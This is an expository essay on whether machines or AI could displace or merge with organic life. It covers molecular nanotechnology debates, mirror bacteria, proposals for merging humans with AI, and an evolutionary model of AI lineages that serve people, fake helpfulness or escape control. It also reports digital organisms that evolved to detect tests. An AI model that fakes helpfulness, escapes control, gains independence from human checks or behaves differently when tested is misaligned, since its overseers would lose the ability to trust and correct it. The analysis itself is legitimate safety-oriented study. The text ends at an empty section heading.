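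Self-assembly depends on bonds of very different strengths. Breaking the hydrogen bond between two water molecules, a weak attraction between the hydrogen of one and the oxygen of the other, takes about 21 kilojoules per mole. Breaking a bond between two carbon atoms takes about 350, while the energy of thermal motion at room temperature is about 2.5. Collisions with surrounding molecules therefore break single hydrogen bonds all the time but leave carbon chains intact. Two proteins that meet at the wrong angle form only a few weak bonds and soon drift apart, while two that meet at the right angle form many and stay together.

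*Hydrogen Bonds and Life in the Universe* examines which elements could form such bonds. Only a few attract electrons strongly enough, and carbon, nitrogen and oxygen are the best suited of those common in the universe. This supports Pace's view that life elsewhere would use much the same elements.

Cells also replace their parts without shutting down. They attach a chemical tag to damaged or unwanted proteins, and a complex called the proteasome cuts the tagged proteins into short pieces. Other enzymes break these down into amino acids, which ribosomes reuse to build new proteins. An adult human makes roughly 300 grams of protein a day this way, several times as much as a typical diet supplies. DNA has two matching strands, so when one is damaged, enzymes can cut out the damaged stretch and rebuild it from the other.

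Living things can reuse material from dead ones because nearly all organisms are made from the same small set of building blocks. Fungi and bacteria, for example, digest a fallen leaf and build their own bodies from its sugars and amino acids. A discarded motor contains useful copper and steel, but somebody has to collect, melt and reshape the metal before it can become part of a new motor.

Chips can't repair themselves the way cells do. They are made in factories that use light to print circuit patterns on a silicon crystal, layer by layer, in rooms almost free of dust. Memory chips often include spare rows of memory cells to replace faulty ones, and error-correcting codes can restore a corrupted bit of data. But neither a chip nor a motor can rebuild its own worn-out parts, such as transistors or bearings, so both depend on a supply of replacements.

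This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of cells, which need constant repair partly because their parts are fragile. Many proteins last only hours or days, while a chip can run for years without maintenance. An industry that replaced its chips every ten years would also be maintaining itself, in the collective way that Butler thought machines could reproduce. The outcome of competition would depend on the total resources each system needs to stay in working order, including those used by the factories that make spare parts.

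### Drexler, Smalley and the molecular assembler

Machines might overcome these disadvantages if engineers could build them as precisely as cells build proteins. Eric Drexler proposed this in *Engines of Creation* (1986). The book describes molecular assemblers, devices that would hold reactive molecules in exactly the right position to bond. Assemblers could build almost anything, including more assemblers. Drexler warned that replicating assemblers could threaten life on Earth, a danger that became known as "grey goo".

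The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecules called fullerenes, thought molecular assemblers were impossible. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces four letters in which he and Drexler argued about it.

Smalley wrote in 2001 that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction, and that these fingers would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to release the atoms. Drexler replied that assemblers neither had nor needed such fingers. Like enzymes and ribosomes, they would position whole molecules, whose atoms stay bonded to their neighbours.

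Smalley argued that the comparison with enzymes led to a dilemma. An assembler that used enzymes would need water, and it could not make anything that is unstable in water. Smalley observed that biology can't make a crystal of silicon, or steel, copper, aluminium or titanium. An assembler that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry that chemists had failed to find for centuries. Smalley also asked how the device would detect that an enzyme was damaged and needed replacing.

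Drexler answered that the right comparison was with a factory. Computers would control the work, conveyors would bring molecules together, and spare components would take over from those that failed. Holding molecules in position would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart, and would make the right reactions happen up to millions of times a second. Shrinking moving parts by a factor of a million would let them move a million times as often, so each kilogram of factory would produce a million times as much.

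In the last letter, Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together rarely produces the intended reaction. Something has to guide many atoms at once along a particular path, as an enzyme does by surrounding them with a large, precisely shaped structure. Smalley thought the reactions that would work reliably without such help probably made up "a very, very short list".

The claim about water was too strong. In the 1980s Alexander Klibanov and colleagues showed that some enzymes work in organic solvents with almost no water. In a 2004 letter that appears in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler wrote that no scientist had been willing to endorse the idea that controlled chemical synthesis requires water. Smalley's point about the short list is harder to answer, because only experiments can show how long the list is. According to *Engineering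 Wet Programmable Nanosystems* (2026), researchers have shown that mechanical positioning of this kind works in principle, but nobody has yet built the machines Drexler described.

The exchange between Drexler and Smalley matters less to whether machines could replace organic life than the alarm over grey goo suggests. Drexler's letters describe factories with "no swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots", and Drexler (2004) says in *You have been 'grey gooed'* that molecular manufacturing would be simpler and more efficient without self-replication. Smalley's dilemma applies only to machines that build themselves one molecule at a time. Ordinary factories already make every material on Smalley's list, using furnaces instead of enzymes. The list could even be an argument for machines, because cells can't produce the useful materials on it.

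### Soft machines in warm water

The physicist Richard Jones thought that Drexler's machines were possible in principle but badly suited to the places where organisms live. He made the case in *Soft Machines* (2004) and summarised it in *The future of nanotechnology* (Physics World, 2004). Drexler had assumed that engineers could easily improve on life because evolution had to use soft materials and unplanned changes. Jones replied that soft materials are the right choice at the nanoscale, where physics differs in several ways from the physics of everyday machines.

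One difference is that water behaves like a thick syrup. Engineers compare the effects of momentum and viscosity by means of the Reynolds number:

Re = (density × speed × size) / viscosity

The Reynolds number, the ratio of inertial to viscous forces in a fluid, is about two million for a person swimming and about 0.00003 for a bacterium a thousandth of a millimetre long that swims at 30 lengths a second. A bacterium that stops swimming coasts for less than the width of an atom, so designs that rely on momentum fail at that scale.

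Surfaces also attract each other strongly at this scale. A miniature submarine in the bloodstream would probably stick to the first thing it touched, and its moving parts might jam.

Finally, surrounding molecules constantly bombard everything, an effect called Brownian motion. If a part has stiffness s, thermal motion shifts it from its resting position by a typical distance of

x = √(kT/s)

where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature, a part with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre moves by about 0.02 nanometres, roughly an eighth of the length of a carbon–carbon bond. A part a hundred times softer moves by 0.2 nanometres, which is longer than the bond.

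Cells make use of this thermal motion. Random knocks bend a motor protein into a new shape, and a chemical reaction then keeps it from bending back. The protein therefore needs to be soft enough to bend. *Pivoting colloidal assemblies exhibit mechanical metamaterial behaviour* (2026) reports that existing synthetic micromachines are too stiff for thermal motion to drive them. The researchers made tiny parts that pivot freely, but they used DNA for the joints.

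Jones concluded that people should stop worrying about grey goo. To succeed, it would have to be better adapted to the Earth than life, which has been evolving for billions of years, and Jones would be "very surprised if we can do better".

Drexler objected by email, and Jones published a summary on a blog named after the book. Drexler had calculated that smooth diamond surfaces would slide over each other with very little friction. He also said that Jones had not proved biology to be highly optimised, because evolution had never explored molecular machines that work without water. Jones thought the calculations underestimated friction but partly accepted the second objection. A design is only optimal for a particular environment, and Jones did not rule out that Drexler's machines might work in a near-perfect vacuum at 3 degrees above absolute zero.

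A reader of the blog suggested a device with a dry interior and a surface designed for water. Jones replied that proteins would stick to the surface and clog the valves and filters. The reader proposed soft coatings and mechanical scrapers, and pointed out that Drexler had designed the machines for room temperature, not 3 degrees.

Thermal motion does not rule out precise machines. The formula for x implies that a stiff enough part moves by much less than the length of a bond. *The hard limits of hard nanotech* adds that scanning microscopes routinely position their tips with atomic precision at room temperature. But these microscopes are large, and a self-copying machine would have to build something comparable at a tiny fraction of the size.

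Progress since then favours Jones's prediction about which approach would succeed first. In Soft Machines' *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, Jones quoted an advocacy group that thought a molecular fabricator could plausibly be built within a decade, but none was. Jones later wrote in Soft Machines' *The slow road to digital matter* that researchers had made little progress on six practical problems identified in 2005. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, an early admirer of *Engines of Creation*, observed in a July 2026 update to *Nanotechnology* (1995) that even people inspired by Drexler had ended up with technology that was "wet, stochastic and dirty". This is stronger evidence about what humans found practical to build than about what much more capable AI systems could build.

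### Did evolution reach the best design?

Jones acknowledged that nobody knows how close life is to the best possible design. To find out, one would need to know how many times life began, what alternatives died out, and whether any disappeared through bad luck. All known organisms descend from a common ancestor, so their shared chemistry can't show that this chemistry is best. They would share it even if it were an accident that later generations could not undo.

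Evolution is poor at undoing such accidents because each step has to work with the parts an organism already has. Nearly all cells use the same code to translate DNA into proteins. A mutation that changed the meaning of one code word would alter thousands of proteins at once and would almost certainly be fatal, even if the new code were better. Selection can therefore improve proteins much more easily than the code, whereas a designer could change both in a single step.

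Organisms also leave some usable chemistry untouched. *Reasons why life on Earth rarely makes fluorine-containing compounds* lists several gaps, including nitrogen-sulfur bonds, and suggests that they arise partly because all of an organism's chemistry has to be compatible. No known organism naturally makes silicon-carbon bonds, but Frances Arnold's laboratory evolved a bacterial protein that does. However, the experimenters had to supply the protein with a reactive silicon compound, and organisms have no known way of making one from rock. This seems to explain why the reaction did not evolve in nature.

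Other alternatives exist only as calculations. Chemistry World reports simulations of a "carbonless DNA", in which boron and nitrogen replace carbon. The simulated molecule is stable and about the same size as ordinary DNA, but this is still far from producing an organism that can copy it.

The larger weakness in the argument is that a machine need not live as a cell does. Jones's case applies to tiny machines in warm water. A metal robot is too big for Brownian motion to matter, and it can keep its electronics dry. Solar panels and chips work in deserts and in orbit, where most organisms can't grow. Being worse than bacteria at living as a cell would hold machines back in soil and sea, but not in those places.

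A material that is excellent for some tasks isn't necessarily excellent for others. The properties that make proteins good at assembly and repair don't make nerve cells fast. How much energy brains and chips need for thinking and how quickly bacteria and factories double are separate questions.

### A rival made of carbon

If carbon is the best material for a self-maintaining system, engineers can use it too. Drexler's machines would consist largely of carbon, in the form of diamond and similar solids. Works in Progress' *Nanotechnology's spring* describes Drexler's original plan as starting with biological molecules and gradually making them more like machines. This would resemble Cairns-Smith's genetic takeover. An artificial rival built from carbon would have many of the material's advantages without being constrained by life's evolutionary history.

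The most closely studied example of such a rival is a mirror-image bacterium. Many biological molecules come in two forms that differ like a left and a right hand. All known life uses right-handed building blocks for DNA and left-handed ones for proteins. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms throughout. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) argue in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that such an organism could work as well as ordinary life, but that evolution could never produce one. Evolution works in small steps, and reversing only some of the molecules would stop the cell from working.

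The danger of a mirror bacterium comes from how it would interact with other life. Enzymes recognise other molecules by shape, so a protein of the opposite handedness often fits them poorly. Viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not infect a mirror one. Many microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest it, and most antibiotics that competing microbes release might not affect it. The immune defences of animals and plants might also fail to recognise it.

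A mirror bacterium would also have a disadvantage, because much of the food in nature has the wrong handedness for it. Adamala and colleagues think it could still spread if it lost far fewer cells to predators and viruses. Suppose that ordinary bacteria in a lake divide at a rate of 1 a day and die at the same rate, so their numbers stay level. Mirror bacteria that divided half as fast but died at a rate of 0.2 a day would increase at a rate of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 a day, which would multiply their numbers tenfold in about eight days.

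Adamala and colleagues compare mirror bacteria to an invasive species that has left its natural enemies behind. They can't rule out that mirror bacteria would spread through many ecosystems and kill a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. According to the accompanying technical report, quoted by McCarty and Moorhouse in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, mirror organisms could drive vulnerable species to extinction. Most of the scientists began as sceptics, and some had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves, but the group now recommends that nobody do so.

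No mirror organism exists, so their argument rests on experiments with mirror-image molecules and on what biologists know about ordinary bacteria. Two members of the group later wrote in Think Global Health that a mirror organism could be possible within 10 to 30 years. *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives a range of 10 to 50 years and quotes one member, the Nobel laureate Jack Szostak, as saying it is probably still some way off.

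Mirror bacteria, whose chemistry would be the mirror image of that of ordinary bacteria, might do enormous damage simply because nothing had evolved to eat them. This undermines the idea that organisms are safe because their chemistry is so good, since the mirror bacteria's chemistry would be no better. Even in the worst case, they would not quite replace DNA-based life, because they would carry mirror-image DNA and many ordinary microbes would probably survive alongside them.

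Machines would have both the advantage and the disadvantage to a greater degree. No virus infects motors and no animal eats solar panels, but almost nothing in nature is in a form that a factory can use without processing. The freedom from enemies may not last, either. In 2016 Japanese researchers described a bacterium, found near a bottle-recycling plant, that digests PET, a plastic that did not exist before the 1940s.

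## The view that humans and machines will depend on each other or merge

For now, people process the raw materials that machines need, and Samuel Butler drew some comfort from this kind of dependence. His 1863 letter to The Press lists the services that machines would need from people, such as feeding them, curing them when they were sick and working up "their corpses into new machines". Butler therefore expected machines to treat people as kindly as people treat horses and dogs. He thought that if humanity died out, machines would be at least as badly off as the people of Britain would be if all their animals died.

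Butler was unsure how long this dependence would last. He wrote that the reproduction of machines would "remain always in our hands", but a few sentences later he wrote that machines might eventually develop reproductive organs, because people had an interest in giving them some. The treatise in *Erewhon* makes a weaker claim. People have only "reason to hope" that machines will treat them kindly, because the machines depend on them "in a great measure". The treatise's author thinks the danger lies in people's readiness to accept such a future.

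Butler's comparison with horses turned out to be less reassuring than he intended. American farms had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920 but only about 3 million in 1960. The number fell because tractors and trucks had taken over the animals' work, not because farmers had become crueller.

People would be safer than horses if they and machines came to reproduce together, so that neither could discard the other. Otherwise, people's safety would depend on whether machines that helped them kept leaving more copies than machines that didn't.

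### Humans and AI as one individual

The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey argues in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* that people and their AI devices could become a single unit of selection. The precedent is the complex cell, which arose when two microbes that had reproduced separately joined. Descendants of one of them, the mitochondria, now supply the cell with energy and pass to its daughter cells when it divides. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* defines such a change as one in which selection begins to act mainly on the whole and the parts lose the ability to reproduce independently, so close cooperation alone is not enough.

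For natural selection to act on pairs of humans and AI systems, the pairs must meet Lewontin's conditions of variation, differences in reproduction, and inheritance. The pairs already vary, because people differ and AI adapts to its users. These differences could affect how many children people have, since phones already influence whom people meet and how they look after their health. The missing condition is inheritance, which would require the pairing to pass from parent to child. Children resemble their parents genetically but may use completely different AI, and then even the most successful pairing ends after one generation.

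Rainey's solution is to copy the contents of a parent's AI device to the child's, so the AI would not have to become part of the human genome. Families already do something similar when they hand down phones with their apps or share subscriptions. A law that required everyone to carry an AI device and pass on its contents would make this inheritance reliable. Rainey calls such an outside arrangement a scaffold, because it lets a group evolve as a unit before its members have any means of reproducing together.

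An experiment in the same paper shows the effect of a scaffold. Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell grew two strains of bacteria that differed only in whether they glowed red or green. They started 60 communities in small wells, each an equal mixture of the two strains, which looked yellow. Every 48 hours they discarded half of the communities and started two new ones from each of the rest, using about 100 cells for each new community. When they chose the survivors at random, the faster-growing green strain had taken over every community after 35 rounds. The mixture persisted when they instead kept the communities closest to yellow.

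Selection on whole communities therefore overcame the advantage of one member, although nothing in the bacteria tied the two strains together. Rainey expects continued selection to favour strains whose interactions keep the mixture stable, so that eventually they would no longer need the scaffold. Theoretical models have produced this result, but the experiment tested only the earlier stage. The human equivalent would be people who could no longer manage without their inherited AI.

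The analogy with mitochondria also suggests that a child should inherit AI from only one parent. If mitochondria from both parents mixed in the child, a harmful variant could spread by copying itself faster than the others. When they come from only one parent, a variant can spread only if its carriers reproduce successfully. Rainey worries more about human interference, because a government or religious group could alter the copied algorithms to promote its own goals.

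One objection is that people have always evolved alongside their tools, including hammers, without merging with them. Rainey replies that AI, unlike a hammer, can learn from its user and respond, so people could come to depend on it much faster.

Rainey considers this kind of transition "imminently realizable", but that description applies only to the copying rule. If a pairing that gives its owners 10% more children than average started in 1% of families, it would take about 48 generations, or at least 1,200 years, to reach half of them. Developers would probably have replaced the software more than a thousand times by then. A company that updated everyone's assistant at once would also erase the inherited differences between families, leaving selection with nothing to act on. For the proposal to work, families would have to keep their own versions, which most people do not do now.

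### A worldwide AI

In 2025 Rainey and another evolutionary biologist, Michael Hochberg, published a broader version of the argument in *PNAS*. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Bownds, 2025) quotes their description of an AI that is "diffuse in structure, nonreplicating, yet unified in function". It would spread through the world's institutions, learn from people and modify its own code.

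*Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025) describes a possible division of work in which humans provide reproduction and energy while AI handles information. The biologists Rainey and Hochberg see early signs of this in AI's influence on people's choice of partner, education and career, and in people's growing reliance on AI for memory and decisions. Hochberg says that the change would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because many earlier transitions also involved a loss of autonomy. But he and Rainey warn that AI could become uncontrollable if it began to evolve through natural selection.

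A single worldwide AI has no rivals and no offspring. It could affect which people had the most children, but there would be no population of human–AI individuals for selection to act on. Bownds suggests that cultures with different AI systems might compete, which would provide variation but not reproduction. Rainey had pointed out in 2023 that one society can replace another, as grey squirrels replaced red ones in parts of Britain, without producing offspring societies the way a beehive produces new hives.

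Depending on AI is also not the same as sharing a mind with it. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, distinguishes five levels of integration. A navigation system is still an external aid even if a person cannot find their way without it. At the highest level, human and machine would maintain and revise the same memories of events and use them for many purposes. Shi finds this level "not established". Evidence for it would include cases where the person's recollections change the machine's record, and where the record changes what the person later remembers or infers. Many biological collectives reproduce as units without thinking as one, so the merger that Rainey describes would not necessarily create a shared mind.

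### Components that begin as tools

Rainey (2026) accepts in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* that a worldwide AI would change selection on humans without creating a new reproducing individual. He compares this case with two others. In one, AI systems might form their own lineages and then enter partnerships with people, as the ancestors of mitochondria did with other microbes. In the other, AI might remain a human product that parents pass to their children.

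Biologists usually explain new kinds of individual by the joining of separate lineages. Rainey calls a transition "autogenic" when a lineage instead produces the new component itself and then comes to reproduce with it. A component that arises within a lineage may stay part of the organism, as a duplicated gene usually does. It may also become a separate population that evolves at its hosts' expense, like the cells of a tumour that spreads between dogs, which descend from an ordinary dog's body cells. In experiments with microbes, mutant cells that exploited a group became its means of reproduction. AI could follow any of these paths, and people might not notice the change because they were used to thinking of AI as a tool.

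Rainey's most practical example is businesses, which vary and compete but don't usually leave offspring that resemble them. If a firm stored its routines, knowledge, training methods and decision rules in a portable AI system, it could copy the system to a new site and recruit people there. The new firm would inherit much of the old one's character. Competition would then favour firms that reproduced reliably. Rainey expects such firms to select, train and keep people according to how well they comply with the AI's routines.

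This is more plausible than inheritance within families, because a firm can open a branch in months and already has a reason to copy whatever works. But the merger would be very unequal, because most of the inheritance would pass through the AI. Unlike a cell, which can normally get mitochondria only from its parent cell, a firm can hire anyone suitable.

Rainey warns that people could end up like mitochondria, whose ancestors lost most of their genes and came under the control of the cell's nucleus. Creating AI would not guarantee people control over the combined individual. Still, mitochondria have lasted for more than a billion years and kept some of their DNA. A merger in which people remained essential would therefore not replace DNA-based life.

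However, partners can stop being essential. In 2016 Anna Karnkowska and colleagues described *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism that has no mitochondria. Its ancestors had them, but acquired bacterial genes that took over an essential task mitochondria usually perform.

### Service to humans as insurance

Humans and AI could also continue to reproduce separately while depending on each other. In November 2026 Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao of the MIT Sloan School of Management published a model of this situation, *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, which takes Butler's remark about kindness as its starting point. The basic version works as follows:

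1. An AI lineage consists of many instances, such as the running copies of one model family. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which takes between three months and a year.
2. A fraction f of the instances serve people, for example by maintaining infrastructure. The rest use all their resources to make more copies. Later generations inherit f.
3. In a normal generation, an instance that serves people leaves fewer offspring than a self-directed one. The cost is a fraction c of its offspring.
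4. With probability p, a shock hits the entire lineage in a given generation. The cause might be a fault in the model's parameters, a shortage of hardware or a coordinated shutdown.
5. After a shock, instances leave offspring only if they recover. The lineage can restore h_A offspring per instance by itself, and people add h_H for each instance they decide to help.
6. People help an instance that served them with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. If s is 1, they always reward the right instances. If it is 1/2, they choose at random.

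Population growth compounds, so one disaster can cancel the gains of many good generations. Suppose shocks occur in 2% of generations, instances that serve people have 10% fewer offspring, people always reward the right instances, and AI can't restore itself. After 50 generations without a shock, a lineage in which a fifth of the instances serve people will be only 36% as large as one in which none do. But the first shock destroys the lineage in which none serve people, because people restore none of it.

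A lineage in which every instance serves people would survive the shock but give up too much growth to do so. After 50 generations that included one shock, the mixed lineage would be about 13 times larger. Service works like an insurance premium, which is wasted money in most years but prevents ruin in a bad one. The instances don't have to understand this, because lineages with too little or too much service become rarer over time.

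Lo and Zhao show that, if people provide only rescue after shocks, selection favours a share of service equal to

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + h_A/h_H)/(2s − 1)

or zero if the formula gives a negative number, and one if it gives more than one. The value of the insurance is p/c, which is 0.02/0.10 = 20% in this example. The rest of the formula reduces this share when people rescue instances that have not helped them, or when the lineage can recover without them.

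The formula implies two thresholds. If AI can't restore itself, selection favours service only when people reward the right instances more than about 85.5% of the time, so even 80% accuracy would produce no service. If people make no mistakes, service still disappears once the lineage can restore about 20% as much as people can. Selection can thus stop favouring service while people still provide more than 80% of a helpful instance's recovery. Smaller failures also add up, so 95% accuracy combined with 10% self-restoration reduces the favoured share of service from 20% to about 4%.

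Rewards in normal times can work much better than rescue. Suppose people also give each instance they judge helpful extra resources, equal to a fraction B of what it would normally use to reproduce. If people judge correctly with probability s, and helping uses a fraction c of the same resources, selection favours helping by every instance when (2s − 1)B is at least c. With 95% accuracy and 10% of resources used for helping, a reward of about 11% is enough. This resembles the rule for helping relatives, with the accuracy of rewards in place of kinship. Butler's dependence argument is therefore incomplete, because even when machines need people, selection does not favour helping them unless helpful machines get more in return.

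### How the incentive can disappear

An AI lineage could spend resources on repairing itself instead of serving people. In the model, selection favours whichever gives more protection for the same resources. Improvements in self-repair could therefore have no effect on service for a long time, then suddenly eliminate it once self-repair became the more protective use of resources.

Dependence can also weaken without better technology. If people can restore only a fixed amount of computing capacity, a larger AI population gets less help per instance. In the example, a lineage that could restore 5% as much capacity as people can would pass the 20% threshold after growing slightly more than fourfold.

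People may also stop rewarding the right systems. Finding out which ones are helpful takes time and money, but if the checks lead to more helpful AI, everyone benefits, including people who never check. Economists call such a benefit a public good. Lo and Zhao assume that people inherit a tendency either to check or to reward AI at random, and that checking reduces how many children they have. If everyone shares the benefits equally, the people who check eventually disappear. In the earlier example, selection would favour any service only if more than 71% of people checked, even if their checks were always right.

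Checking can persist if those who do it keep enough of the benefit for themselves. If enough people check, more checking leads to more helpful AI, which makes checking more worthwhile. Human evolution is too slow for this to matter much in the coming decades. The same problem could arise much faster among companies, since a firm that pays for careful tests also improves the AI its competitors buy. A government could tax all the companies to fund the tests.

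In another part of the model, people who can manage without AI have fewer children in normal times, but only they reproduce if AI fails. If AI failed in 6% of human generations and independent people otherwise had 30% fewer children, selection would favour independence in 6/30, or 20%, of people. More reliable AI would make this share smaller. Lo and Zhao assume that people need this independence to restrict AI, so greater reliability could gradually weaken human control.

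Strict penalties for self-directed AI can also fail. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, service reduces an AI's offspring by 10%, faking helpfulness by 15% and escaping control by 20%, and evaluators misjudge 10% of systems. Selection favors genuine service only if the penalty removes between about 12% and 56% of an offending system's offspring. A weaker penalty favors ignoring people, and a stronger one favors faking, because honest systems sometimes suffer the penalty by mistake while successful fakes never do.

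### When some help is too little

Even if selection continues to favour some service, people might not survive. Lo and Zhao assume that serving instances raise human population growth, that self-directed ones reduce it, and that both effects increase as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If these effects can grow without limit, the benefits outweigh the harm only when

f > β₋/(β₊ + β₋)

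where β₊ measures the benefit from service and β₋ the harm from self-direction. In the earlier example, f is at most 20%. Each serving instance would therefore have to do more than four times as much good as each self-directed one does harm. If it did less good than that, and AI could outgrow the human population without human help, the number of people would eventually fall towards zero although some AI systems were still helping them.

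AI that could not recover at all without people would be less dangerous. As the human population shrank, people could restore less AI after each shock, so the AI population would collapse too, and people could then recover. In the model, such an AI population never drives humanity to extinction, even if it serves people very little. This supports Butler's conclusion that dependence would protect people, but not the expectation that machines would treat them kindly.

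If AI can partly restore itself and human help becomes more effective as the human population grows, the outcome may depend on luck. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point, varying only the timing of the shocks. In 52%, service reached the level needed for lasting human growth within ten human generations. Early shocks could help people by slowing the growth of AI until human support became more valuable.

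Lo and Zhao also tried 400,000 random combinations of values, assuming that AI could not restore itself and got no rewards in normal times. Under the condition above, 2.4% of the combinations produced enough service for human survival. When they added a reward of 20% in normal times, the figure rose to 36.4%. These percentages are not probabilities of human survival, because the ranges of values were illustrative and nobody knows how often a shock would destroy every AI instance that people did not restore.

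### Limits of the model and signs of weakening dependence

The insurance argument assumes that instances of the same lineage behave differently, with some serving people while others copy themselves, but copies of one model may act alike. Lo and Zhao calculate that if all of them do the same thing in each generation, selection favours either full service or none. With the same shock probability and cost as before, and perfect accuracy, selection would favour no service once AI could restore about 0.6% as much as people, compared with the 20% at which mixed service disappears. The basic model may therefore greatly overstate how much independence is safe.

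Many of the results also assume that AI lineages immediately adopt the share of service that selection favours. In simulations of what happens after human control ends, this adjustment typically took between 12 and 45 human generations, so AI could appear helpful for centuries after selection had turned against service. The model assumes AI's effects on human population growth rather than deriving them from how people would obtain food, work or energy. It also leaves out AI systems that foresee these pressures and plan around them.

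Based on the model, operators could record how much computing capacity AI systems restored after each large failure without human decisions or labour, and compare it with how much people restored. If the ratio rose from one failure to the next, dependence would be weakening. In Lo and Zhao's example, the ratio would matter long before it reached one half. The number of repair staff would be a poorer measure, because people could automate repairs and still decide which systems to restore.

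Stronger evidence would be a system that kept running on computers it had obtained itself after people stopped supporting it. Even then, it would depend on people until it could replace worn-out chips and power equipment without human-run factories.

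## Can software copy itself with inherited variation?

An AI system that obtained its own computers could keep running after its owners stopped supporting it, but it would not evolve unless its copies differed from one another and passed the differences on. Since about 1990, researchers have studied software whose copies do both. The early programs were a few dozen instructions long, and the newest are very small language models.

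### Tierra and Avida

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer in which programs compete for memory and processor time. Ray wrote a single ancestor program of 80 instructions. It located its own beginning and end, calculated its length, copied itself into free memory and started the copy. Tierra occasionally mutated programs by flipping a bit. When the memory was about 80% full, it removed programs, starting with old ones and those that made many errors.

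Ray designed the ancestor only to reproduce, but a single flipped bit could give rise to the first parasites. The flip changed the marker at the start of the copying routine into the one that normally stood at the end of the program. The program then measured itself as 45 instructions long and produced offspring without a copying routine, which could reproduce only by running a neighbour's. Resistant hosts evolved, then parasites that got around the resistance, and then programs that took over a parasite's processor time to copy themselves.

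Ray chose a simulated computer partly for safety, since programs that evolved on real machines might be hard to eradicate. A simulated computer could also run on new hardware when the old machines became obsolete. He also wanted to avoid ordinary machine code, in which almost any random change stops a program from working. Tierra's language had only 32 instructions, and its programs found pieces of code by matching patterns instead of using exact addresses, so more mutants survived.

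A later system, Avida, gave programs extra processing time for solving logic problems. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues started populations from a 50-instruction ancestor that could copy itself but could not solve any of these problems. The hardest of the nine tasks was to compare two strings of 32 bits and mark every position where they agreed. The shortest program the researchers could write for this had 19 instructions. Of 50 populations, 23 evolved a solution, building on simpler functions that had also earned extra processing time. In the population they examined most closely, the solution depended on 35 of the program's 60 instructions. It also depended on the immediately preceding mutation, which had cut fitness by more than half.

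Evolution in these systems eventually levelled off. A decade after Ray's paper, Standish's *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* measured the complexity of Tierra's programs over a run of six billion instructions. The longest grew from 80 instructions to several hundred, but the amount of code that affected their behaviour did not increase. Standish wrote that Tierra and Avida produce a rich variety of organisms at first, "yet ultimately peter out". The usual explanation is that the programs soon exhaust the opportunities in a simple environment.

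Tierra therefore showed decades ago that software can meet Lewontin's conditions. It did not show that evolving software would keep improving, or that a program as large as a modern AI system could evolve in the same way.

### Replicators in random code

Ray and Lenski's group both wrote their first replicators by hand. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues tested whether replicators could appear without anyone writing them. They filled a computer's memory with 131,072 random programs of 64 bytes each, in a language with ten commands. In every round they paired programs at random, joined each pair into one program, ran it and split it again. Nothing rewarded copying, but programs that overwrote their partners with copies of themselves became more common. In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds.

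Takeovers were about as frequent when the researchers switched off random mutation. They concluded that replicators arose mostly because programs rewrote themselves and one another. Some of the same researchers have since revised that conclusion. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, developed a test for whether a program copies itself, so they could separate the first replicator's appearance from its spread. The original system went through about five million programs before producing a replicator. Drawing bytes completely at random took 29 million programs, while drawing them from a mixture richer in commands and in the number 64, the distance between the two joined programs, took 94,000. Replicators needed interaction between programs to spread, but interaction was not an especially good way to find one.

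Whether replicators arise on their own depends heavily on the programming language. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, in which the shortest replicator they could write was 60 bytes long. A modified version allowed a 25-byte replicator. No replicator arose on its own in either language in billions of executions, although handwritten ones often took over.

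Replicators can appear among random programs largely because they can be short. One random program in 29 million is a replicator, which is close to the odds of guessing three particular bytes, about one in 17 million. If all 25 bytes of a replicator had to be exactly right, the odds would be one in 10⁶⁰. A language model's file contains billions of bytes, so we shouldn't expect one that copies itself to appear by chance, and a person or another AI system would have to write the first.

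Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, asked whether replicators that arise from random code can also evolve to do something useful. They started with 524,288 random 32-byte programs for the Z80, a processor common in early home computers. They divided the programs into 32 groups and gave each group a different polynomial to calculate. Correct answers raised a program's chance of getting to interact from 30% to as much as 100%. An interaction produced a copy only if the program contained working instructions for copying itself.

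Replication and arithmetic evolved together, but the number of solved tasks fell as the first successful replicators spread, because they used all 32 bytes for copying. More compact replicators, which needed only a few bytes for copying, then took over. They had room left for arithmetic and survived mutations better. Rewards for arithmetic sped up the shift to compact replicators, but it also happened without them.

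The harder polynomials required exchange between groups. When 5% of interactions drew a partner from the whole population, solutions to easy tasks could spread to groups working on harder ones. Without this exchange, even a population 32 times larger than a normal group made little progress on a single difficult task.

Some programs evolved to behave differently during tests. The researchers penalised long calculations in the test but not in the interactions where copying took place. The test also usually put a nonzero number in a part of the processor that always held zero during interactions. In a minority of runs, programs evolved to check this number and stop early only if it wasn't zero. The change only saved time, but it shows that selection can produce test detection in a program far too small to understand what a test is. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's concern about judging AI systems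 by their behaviour therefore applies even if the systems aren't intelligent.

Populations solved more of the hard tasks when Cicala and colleagues copied the programs automatically, which left all 32 bytes free for arithmetic. A breeder who handles the copying can thus get better results than natural selection among programs that must copy themselves. The short programs and narrow range of tasks also limited what could evolve.

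### A language model that trains its offspring

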